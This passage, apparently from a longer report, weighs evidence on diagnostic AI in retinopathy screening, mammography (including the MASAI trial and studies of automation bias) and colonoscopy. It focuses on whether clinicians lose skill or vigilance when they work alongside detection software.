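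A diagnostic program tends to make the same mistakes in every clinic that uses it, whereas the mistakes of human graders are largely independent of one another. Hanhart and Zohar cite a sepsis warning system used in hundreds of American hospitals, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. Abràmoff and colleagues describe a milder case in IDx-DR. It raised more false alarms in people under 65, probably because younger people often have a shiny membrane over the retina that the program can mistake for fatty deposits.

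This is the best of the three replies, because good average reliability can hide a complete failure in a small group. If a program misses 13 of every 100 people with retinopathy, those 13 could include all five who also have a particular eye condition. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant differences in sensitivity by age, sex, race or ethnicity. But the program missed only 25 people in the trial, and only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, so the trial could easily have failed to detect a difference. However, a consistent error is easier to correct than thousands of separate human ones, if somebody notices it.

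**Population evidence and individual patients.** Hanhart and Zohar are right that accuracy rates do not settle an individual case, but the same objection would apply to prescribing drugs based on trials in other people, or to relying on a radiologist's track record, which is also an average. If 98% of a clinic's negative results are correct, a doctor has good reason to rely on one of them, unless the doctor knows something about the patient that changes the odds. Their reply therefore supports only the sensible advice to ask whether the patient resembles those in the trial.

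Durán and Jongsma set aside another worry, that relying on good algorithms could leave health workers without proper training. Yet their argument depends on skilled readers. The trial could measure IDx-DR's reliability only because three people in Wisconsin could grade retinal photographs unaided. Testing the next version, or the same version on a new population, will require people who can still do this.

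### Where no specialist would have looked

These replies assume that a patient who is not screened by AI would see a human expert, but often the patient would see nobody. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that fewer than 60% of Americans with diabetes are screened yearly, as recommended. In Denmark, 36% of people with type 2 diabetes missed their recommended screening interval in 2023, according to *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*. AI is not the only remedy. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, England's national programme uses human graders and was screening 2.2 million people a year by 2017–2018, with an uptake of 82.7%.

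Autonomous screening can reach people whom specialists were not reaching. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) showed this in a randomised trial with young people, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Faster results may also make patients more likely to attend follow-up. In a Rwandan trial described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, 51.5% of patients referred after AI screening went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% in the other group. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* describes an American programme in which follow-up was 35.5% with IDx-DR and 12% without it. This comparison was not randomised, and Chen and Chen attribute the improvement to differences in how the clinics worked and communicated with patients, not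 to the algorithm alone.

In a hypothetical district, 100 people have more than mild retinopathy and only ten of them would normally see an eye specialist. If IDx-DR screened everyone and performed as it did in the trial, it would flag 87 of them. At the Rwandan rate of attendance, about 45 would reach a specialist. No doctor in the district could have questioned any of the results, but more than four times as many people would have had their disease examined. In a city hospital where an ophthalmologist already examines nearly every patient with diabetes, replacing that examination with the program could easily make care worse. The ophthalmologist might also notice glaucoma, another cause of blindness, which IDx-DR does not screen for.

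The reply about questioning a colleague is much weaker in the district, because there is no colleague to question. Hanhart and Zohar advise hospitals to ask what a program lets a clinician do who doubts its reading, and to regard a program that offers nothing as turning its users into "signatories". That is good advice for a hospital with eye specialists, but it would be a poor reason to reject the program in the district. The clinic should still have a way to refer a patient whose symptoms don't fit a negative result. The reply about population evidence is a reason to test the program on local patients first, not to reject screening there.

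The reply about shared errors still holds, and it matters more in the district than in the city. The FDA judged the risk from missed cases acceptable partly because patients would be screened again and should still see their eye doctor as usual. Where there is no eye doctor, patients have only the repeat screening. It helps if the disease progresses and becomes easier to detect, but a patient whose eyes the program reads badly may get the same wrong answer next year.

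Specialists elsewhere will not notice the problem in their usual work either. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues point out that retinal specialists never see the patients the program clears, who may be 85% to 90% of those screened. As with the ECG network, somebody would have to examine a random sample of people with negative results to find the missed cases.

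## AI in breast cancer screening

The best evidence on AI in breast cancer screening comes from a Swedish trial in which at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI cut the number of readings by almost half, and the radiologists found more cancers. The trial is the clearest case so far of diagnostic AI helping patients, but using AI this way also gives radiologists much less practice reading mammograms.

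### Why two people read each mammogram

Screening programmes invite women without symptoms to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so readers typically find cancer in only about five of every 1,000 women. In double reading, two people examine each mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* favour double reading over single reading. According to an evidence summary by the Commission, double reading has a sensitivity of 83%, compared with 75% for single reading, and finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women.

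The two readings are not always independent. *Breast screening* (2024), the official guidance for mammogram readers in England, requires double reading and lets services hide the first reader's opinion from the second. In the part of Sweden where the trial took place, the second reader sees the first reader's opinion. Both programmes need two readings per woman, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

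### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used a commercial program to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and was meant to assign each score to roughly a tenth of mammograms. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious places, but radiologists were supposed to switch on these marks only at the end of their own reading.

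Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the double-reading group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765).

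Detecting more cancers is not always better, because some would never have harmed the woman. A stricter test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, often because a lump has appeared. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The 18% upper limit met the trial's aim, which was to show that AI would not raise the number by more than 20%.

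Sensitivity, calculated as the share of known cancers found at screening, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI group had about 82 interval cancers and the other group about 93, so most of the improvement in sensitivity came from the 76 additional cancers found at screening. Because participants were randomly assigned, the group screened without AI probably had a similar number of cancers that were still undetected. Some will be found at the next screening, when treatment may be harder, and others might never have caused harm. Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, but none of those in the milk ducts were of the lowest grade.

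The radiologists did not always follow the program. It flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier report on the first 80,000 women, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) had hoped that seeing the scores would make radiologists readier to recall women with high scores and prevent needless recalls of women with low ones. They also warned that radiologists might come to rely too much on AI-supported reading if it proved safe.

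As of July 2026, the European guidelines suggested using AI to support double reading but advised against AI-supported single reading. The evidence for both recommendations was very uncertain. MASAI combines AI-supported single and double reading.

### One radiologist's year

The English guidance requires each reader to report at least 5,000 cases a year, including at least 4,000 screening cases and 1,500 first readings. A 44.2% cut would take a radiologist from 5,000 screening readings a year to about 2,790, which is below both the English minimum and 3,500, the lowest number the European guidelines suggest. To still read 5,000 after the cut, a radiologist would need to have read almost 9,000 before it.

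A service could instead give the remaining readings to fewer radiologists. Twenty radiologists who each do 5,000 readings do 100,000 in total. After the cut there would be 55,800, enough to keep eleven of them at the minimum. Those eleven would get as much practice as before, but the other nine would have to stop reading screening mammograms.

It is unclear how much skill a radiologist would lose by reading less. According to *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021), minimum reading requirements range from 480 mammograms a year in the United States to 5,000 in Europe. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, describes a Norwegian study of 2.3 million examinations read by 121 radiologists. Sensitivity rose with the number of readings a year, up to 10,000, but the differences were small. On that evidence, a fall from 5,000 to 2,790 might do little harm. But the examinations date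 from 2006 to 2016, before the current generation of AI, so the study compares radiologists who read different numbers of mammograms without it.

Almost all the readings eliminated in MASAI were second readings, because someone still had to read every mammogram once. The table applies the results for the first 80,000 women to a radiologist who starts with 2,500 first readings and 2,500 second readings a year. It leaves out the panels that discuss difficult cases, so the total after the change is closer to 2,700 than to 2,790.

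| | Ordinary double reading | MASAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First readings | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Second readings | 2,500 | About 200 |
| Readings of a mammogram with a detected cancer | About 25 | About 28 |

The radiologist would still easily meet the English requirement for first readings. The lost readings were also the less independent ones where second readers can see their colleague's opinion, as in southern Sweden. But none of the remaining 2,700 readings would be fully unaided, because the radiologist sees the AI's risk score before looking at the image.

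AI could slow trainees' progress by reducing the number of cases they read. In England, new consultants must have read at least 5,000 cases as trainees before they can settle disagreements between other readers. At 2,500 cases a year, that takes two years. If a trainee's reading fell by 44.2%, to 1,395 cases a year, it would take more than three and a half. Services could avoid this delay, because the English software lets trainees enter a reading after others have finished with the case, without counting it towards the result. A service could therefore give trainees as many mammograms as before, with the AI's output hidden, if it were willing to pay for readings it no longer needed.

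MASAI's rules would create another difficulty for beginners. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could be the sole reader of a mammogram. This was a sensible precaution, but it left newer radiologists in the AI group with only the highest-risk cases. A service screening 50,000 women a year would have about 3,600 of these, so a beginner who read them all would still not reach 5,000. Lång and colleagues expect the experience rule to need revision.

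### A different mix of cases

The table shows that a radiologist would see about as many cancers as before. Nearly all the readings no longer done would be of normal mammograms. But radiologists also need to know how much healthy breasts vary, or they will recall too many women.

The cancers would also be distributed differently. Radiologists found about one cancer per 200 women in ordinary double reading. They found one per 14 mammograms with a score of 10, one per 212 with a score of 8 or 9, and six in 30,464, or about one per 5,000, with a score of 1 to 7.

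For the radiologist in the table, about 26 of the 28 readings with a cancer would come from a high-risk list of about 360 readings. The other two would be among 2,300 mammograms that nobody else reads. About 1,900 of those 2,300 would have scores from 1 to 7, and the radiologist would find a cancer among them only once every two or three years.

Radiologists would have to catch the cancers the AI underestimates in these low-scoring mammograms. Each radiologist would be working alone, seeing a low score and knowing from years of experience that low scores are nearly always right. The six cancers show that catching such cases is possible, although some of the women may have been recalled because they had reported a lump. To measure oversight, a programme would need to know how many cancers radiologists missed in this group. It could estimate that number by re-examining the earlier mammograms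 of women who later had an interval cancer.

### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

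| Experience | Correct classifications with correct advice | Correct classifications with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to be right when the advice was wrong, which supports the view that checking an algorithm takes skill at reading images. But even they were wrong in more than half of those cases.

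The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was correct, as in the Czech experiment with ECGs. If an AI were wrong in one case in 100, the very experienced radiologists' advantage on those cases would raise their overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The experiment can't show how much of the error the AI's advice caused. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. The 12 mammograms may have been hard to classify anyway. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision about the patient, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step.

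The planted errors are another limitation, because they made the advice wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Radiologists who noticed this may have become more suspicious than they would be at work, where they might go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake. Radiologists may also have been less careful because no patient would be harmed. Suspicion and carelessness would have opposite effects on how often they followed wrong advice, so the experiment gives no reliable estimate of how often this happens in practice. A single test also cannot show whether the same people would become better or worse at resisting wrong advice over several years.

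Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied how a real AI program's mistakes affected readers. Ten readers from the English screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. In 14 of the cases, the program had missed a cancer. Median sensitivity for these cases fell from 71% without AI (about ten of the 14 cancers) to 39% with it (five or six). With AI, the readers also moved their eyes to new places slightly less often, which suggests a less thorough search.

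In another 14 cases, the program had marked something in a healthy breast. The readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled on their own, but only two after seeing the program's marks, which had suspicion scores of 35% or less. A low score may have reassured the readers even when it came with a mark.

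Both changes could also mean that the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone. The reading with AI always came second, so the program may not have caused all of the change. Having half the readers start with the AI would help separate its effect from that of reading order.

These results are compatible with MASAI's. Suppose an AI flags 90 of 100 cancers and misses ten. If radiologists would find seven of those ten on their own but only four with the AI, three patients miss an early diagnosis because of the AI. The AI still does more good than harm if its marks lead radiologists to find at least four additional cancers among the other 90. A screening programme could therefore detect more cancers overall while its radiologists became worse at correcting the AI.

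Another experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, tested whether reading the mammogram first protects radiologists from the AI's errors. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, and his colleagues had six radiologists read 200 mammograms and secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the suggestion first, they followed the error in 36.1% of cases. When they had already made their own reading, they changed it to match the error in 33.9%. MASAI's rule about keeping the marks hidden may therefore protect radiologists less than it seems, although six readers are too few to be sure.

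Adding heat maps to the suggestions roughly halved both rates, a better result than most earlier studies of explanations found. But the radiologists always read with heat maps last, after seeing the same mammograms twice. The least experienced radiologists benefited most, and their rate for suggestions shown first fell from 41.7% to 20.0%.

Some of the newer evidence is encouraging. In an eye-tracking study reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more time looking at actual lesions. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate close to that of breast specialists. That could help patients in places without a specialist. But as with the general practitioner and the mole program, higher accuracy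 with AI does not mean that radiologists catch its mistakes.

### The earlier experience with computer-aided detection

Radiologists had already spent years working with simpler software, computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious places on mammograms. In the United States, regulators approved it, insurers paid for it and many clinics adopted it. Pesapane recounts in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. Lång and colleagues cite one in which detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced CAD, a change that could be due to chance. Detection of invasive cancers did not rise, and CAD caused more false alarms.

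The usual explanation is that the software was not good enough. Pesapane and his colleagues suggest that radiologists' behaviour may have contributed, because some relied too heavily on the software's marks and others abandoned a correct first reading. This is plausible, but the effect of their behaviour is hard to separate from that of the poor marks. A radiologist who sees many false marks each day may reasonably start ignoring them, as the breast radiologists at Urbanside did, and then ignore the occasional correct one too.

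MASAI showed marks on only about 30% of mammograms to try to prevent this. It also tested radiologists and software together in ordinary screening, so its benefits are much better established than CAD's were when clinics adopted CAD. Yet similar behaviour appears with newer programs. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for nearly 55,000 women, and screening found 4% more cancers. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reported concerns that the radiologists agreed too often with the AI's false alarms and too rarely with its correct ones.

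### Nobody has measured unaided skill

No published study appears to have tested whether radiologists become worse at reading mammograms on their own after working with AI. Sánchez's search found direct evidence of such a loss of skill only in colonoscopy. The reader studies compare performance with and without AI over a few weeks or months, so they measure AI's immediate influence rather than its lasting effect.

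MASAI's procedure may have helped to prevent a loss of skill, which the trial was not designed to detect. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide whether to read mammograms from the AI group or the ordinary group, so each radiologist read without AI in about half of their sessions. Most were also very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A programme that used AI for every woman would not give its radiologists this regular practice in reading without it.

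The control group is a rough check on whether the radiologists' detection declined, since the same radiologists read its mammograms throughout the trial. They found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,000 women in that group and about 4.6 per 1,000 among the remaining 13,000. The difference is about six cancers, well within what chance could produce. Double reading could hide a decline in one radiologist if the other still caught the cancer, and 20 months may be too short for a decline to appear.

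England is well placed to do better because its readers already take part in external quality assurance schemes, and the programme keeps yearly figures on how many women each reader recalls and how many cancers each finds. If the schemes tested every reader without AI before a service introduced it and again each year afterwards, England could see whether unaided skill was declining. The first test is essential because, as ECG reading shows, a decline is hard to establish without a baseline.

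## Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

Unlike in mammography, researchers have measured how well doctors perform colonoscopies without AI both before and after they started using it. A Polish study found that experienced doctors working without AI detected fewer precancerous growths after its introduction than before. A Japanese study and a Norwegian one found no such decline.

### A box around a polyp

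In a colonoscopy, the doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large intestine, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor looks for polyps, small growths that may be flat, pale or half hidden behind a fold. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer over several years. The doctor can usually remove them during the procedure.

Detection software, often called CADe (for computer-aided detection), analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp. The doctor then looks closer and decides whether the box contains a polyp or only a bubble or a fold. Checking the software means dismissing false boxes and noticing polyps that have no box. Noticing unboxed polyps takes much the same skill as a colonoscopy without AI. The doctor also still has to steer the scope well, because the software can't mark a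 polyp that never appears on the screen.

The usual measure of that skill is the adenoma detection rate. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer afterwards. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that this is because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the lining. The rate is crude, since a doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas scores the same as a doctor who finds all five. It also depends on the patients, because adenomas are more common in men and older people.

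In trials, AI usually raises the adenoma detection rate. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Results in everyday practice are more mixed. When Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried the software for three months, the rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without, and the hospital stopped using it.

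### Four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial of AI for bowel cancer screening, and the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still worked without AI on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from those days with colonoscopies from before the software arrived, using about three months on each side. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the software.

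Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. If the fall is real and AI caused it, about 60 in every 1,000 patients examined without AI would leave with undetected adenomas that the same doctors would have found before.

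An accompanying comment, quoted in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Other results from the study are less clear. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the difference could be due to chance. The average for advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06.

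Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find these results hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. Their objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, because that number fell by about a fifth, as did the detection rate, and the study was too small to measure it precisely. The result for advanced adenomas is a better reason for doubt. But advanced adenomas tend to be large, so a doctor who had become less thorough might still notice most of them and miss mainly small ones. The decline would then be real but would harm fewer patients than the fall in the detection rate suggests.

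### What else changed in Poland

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This let the centres take more patients from the waiting list who had symptoms or other medical reasons for a colonoscopy. The number of these diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that this increase might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found less. This is possible, but the count excludes the screening colonoscopies that had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

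A change in the patients is a more serious possibility. Those examined without AI in the later period were slightly younger (a median age of 59, compared with 62) and more often men. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and a rough calculation also suggests that age alone does not explain it. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by six. That does not fit a three-year drop in the median age.

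Unrecorded differences between patients are harder to rule out. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients, and people from the waiting list may have differed from earlier patients in other ways. Zhou also finds it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

The colonoscopies performed with AI add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, compared with 28.4% of those performed without AI a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about 20% in relative terms, so a rate of about 34% might have been expected. Perhaps the doctors' attention had declined more than the software could make up for. It seems at least as likely that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Chance could also explain the difference between 25.3% and 28.4%.

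One centre also had a large influence on the result. Its rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while another centre's rate fell by less than one percentage point. Without the first centre, the published counts give a fall from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the centres with the highest initial rates may be partly regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Still, the rate fell at all four centres.

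Both sides of the dispute argue from the study's short duration. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period because experienced doctors' skills would be unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons other than AI. Osmani replies that a true loss of skill would also be surprising in so short a time, and that the doctors may only have changed their habits. The study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped here because a faster withdrawal gives less time to look.

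Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a less alarming interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot polyps may put less effort into watching for them and more into exposing the whole lining or deciding what to do about each polyp. If so, some other part of their work should have improved, but the study did not measure how well they exposed the lining. A patient examined without AI would still be worse off unless the doctor went back to watching closely.

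In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the study as hypothesis-generating rather than as proof. They point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has similarly weakened pilots' manual flying. They also agree with another letter that the loss might be greater for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of precancerous growth. These look different from ordinary adenomas and take more effort to detect, and the study's detection rate did not count them. The reply contains no new data on the patients, so the main objection still stands.

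### Three years at a Japanese centre

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed detection software in half of its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The doctors worked in both kinds of room, so they alternated between working with and without AI, as in Poland.

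*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a comparison of 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 doctors, half done with AI and half without. The researchers selected the colonoscopies by propensity score matching, which pairs patients with similar recorded characteristics, such as age. They also divided the doctors into high detectors, whose detection rate before AI was at least 25%, and low detectors.

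Okumura and colleagues tracked each group's performance over time with a running total called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"). In a simple version with a target of 25%, a colonoscopy in which the doctor finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total, and one without an adenoma subtracts 0.25. The total stays near zero for a doctor who performs on target, climbs for a better one, and starts to drift down for one who is losing skill. Neither group declined in the rooms without AI. The high detectors' line climbed faster as time went on, and the low detectors' line showed no significant change.

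The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) makes too strong a claim when it calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software does not deskill doctors. As the editorial notes, the study took place at one centre, left out beginners, and included developers of the software among its authors. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so improvement for other reasons over the three years could have hidden a small loss of skill due to AI.

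Henry and East raise a different concern about the Japanese results, that the boxes may draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. In the rooms with AI, 3.0% of the growths were high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) and 0.7% were invasive cancers, compared with 4.6% and 1.8% in the rooms without AI.

The counts in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from Okumura's group, make this less worrying. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, which is almost the same rate per patient because the two groups were the same size. The percentages differ more because they appear to be shares of all the growths found, and doctors with AI found many more small ones. Doctors found 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, which is a larger difference. But the cancers averaged 20.6 millimetres across, so a distracting box is unlikely to have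 made doctors overlook many of them. Okumura's group thinks it more likely that the patients in the two kinds of room differed in some way that the matching didn't account for.

That explanation makes the software look better but weakens the study a little, since unrecorded differences between patients could also affect the detection rates. These differences matter less for the question of deskilling, which depends on the trend within the rooms without AI. They could hide a decline there only if the patients in those rooms had become steadily more likely to have adenomas.

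### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors use AI for a while and then stop. (Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six were experienced, having done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025.

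Pedersen and colleagues counted the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, instead of using the adenoma detection rate. Norway's national registry records this measure without waiting for a laboratory to examine the tissue. It leaves out the smallest polyps, which are the least dangerous, but the doctors estimated the sizes themselves, so one doctor may have counted a polyp that another would have judged too small.

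| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last, which would have meant that the doctors had learned from the boxes to see polyps on their own. The rate afterwards was still 4.4 points higher than at the start, but most of that difference came from a change in who was doing the colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors, who had relatively low rates, performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, compared with 299 in the first. The other four found polyps in 37.5% of colonoscopies before AI and 38.8% after it. An analysis that adjusted for differences between doctors also showed almost no change.

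The less experienced doctors' last phase came on average about 17 months after their first, so they might have been expected to improve with practice. Their results stayed flat, possibly because AI had a harmful effect that cancelled out the benefit of practice. But Pedersen and colleagues cite another study in which trainees' adenoma detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so a flat result may be normal. There is no way to tell without a group that trained over the same period without AI.

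For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the last phase and the first was 0.93, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. Before AI, these doctors found a polyp in 28.3% of colonoscopies and none in 71.7%, so the odds of finding one were 0.283 divided by 0.717, or about 0.39. Multiplying those odds by each end of the range and converting back gives rates of roughly 23% and 31%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two.

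A loss of five points would be nearly as large as the one reported in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues did not find deskilling among experienced doctors, but their study was too small to rule out a substantial loss of skill. Three of the six doctors had lower rates after AI than before, including one whose rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, and the other three had higher rates.

The experienced doctors' results also call for caution because the software had not helped them find more polyps while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively, and some found its sound signal disturbing. Doctors who pay little attention to the boxes are unlikely to become dependent on them.

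### Comparing the three studies

| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 53, no beginners | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| AI at the time of the unaided colonoscopies | In use on other days | In use in other rooms | Taken away |
| What counted as a detection | An adenoma | An adenoma | A polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Length of study | About 6 months | 3 years | About 3.5 years |
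| Result without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | No clear change |

Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish and Norwegian results may differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, when its influence should be strongest. The Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any bad habits may have worn off. This is plausible, but it does not explain the Japanese results, because those doctors also kept using AI and did not get worse. However, the Japanese study lasted much longer, so its doctors may have recovered from an early decline, or their general improvement may have hidden one.

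The Polish and Norwegian results also conflict less than they seem to, because both are compatible with a moderate loss of skill. The adjusted odds ratio in Poland was 0.69, with a plausible range of 0.53 to 0.89. The range for experienced doctors in Norway was 0.76 to 1.12. Any value between 0.76 and 0.89 would fit both studies and, from a starting rate of 28%, would mean a loss of roughly two to five percentage points. This is not an estimate of the true effect, because the two studies measured different things under different conditions.

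### Lost skill, lowered vigilance or different patients

If the Polish doctors had lost skill, they would have done worse even when trying their hardest, for example in a test with recorded videos. The loss should also have grown with longer use of AI and lasted after the software was removed. Nothing in the three studies shows this pattern. It would be strange for doctors with almost 28 years' experience to lose so much skill within three months, when they were still working without AI on many days.

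Lowered vigilance could appear much faster. A doctor who gets used to the software's help may search less actively, and may keep doing so on days when the software is off. Zhou describes an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the videos. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors start looking for the AI's boxes instead of polyps. The experiment did not test whether the habit continues without the AI. If it does, it should fade fairly quickly after the software is removed, which would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian results.

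A different mix of patients would lower detection whether or not doctors had ever used AI. It would also lower detection on days with AI, as seems to have happened in Poland. Patient mix and lowered vigilance explain the Polish figures better than lost skill does, and both may have contributed.

What a hospital should do depends on the cause. Doctors who have lost skill need retraining. Doctors whose attention has slipped may only need to know that they are finding less, or to take more time over each withdrawal. If the patients have changed, neither measure would help, because the doctors are not performing any worse.

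### An American study with a comparison group

None of the three studies included doctors who worked over the same period without ever using AI. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) did include such a group. The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, randomly selected facilities to receive detection software. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 facilities without it.

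Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors who performed the colonoscopies without AI had been using it on other patients and might have become worse at working without it. Doctors at facilities that had no software could not have become worse in this way, so the American results show that AI can raise detection above what doctors achieved before they had it. These results don't rule out some exaggeration in the earlier trials.

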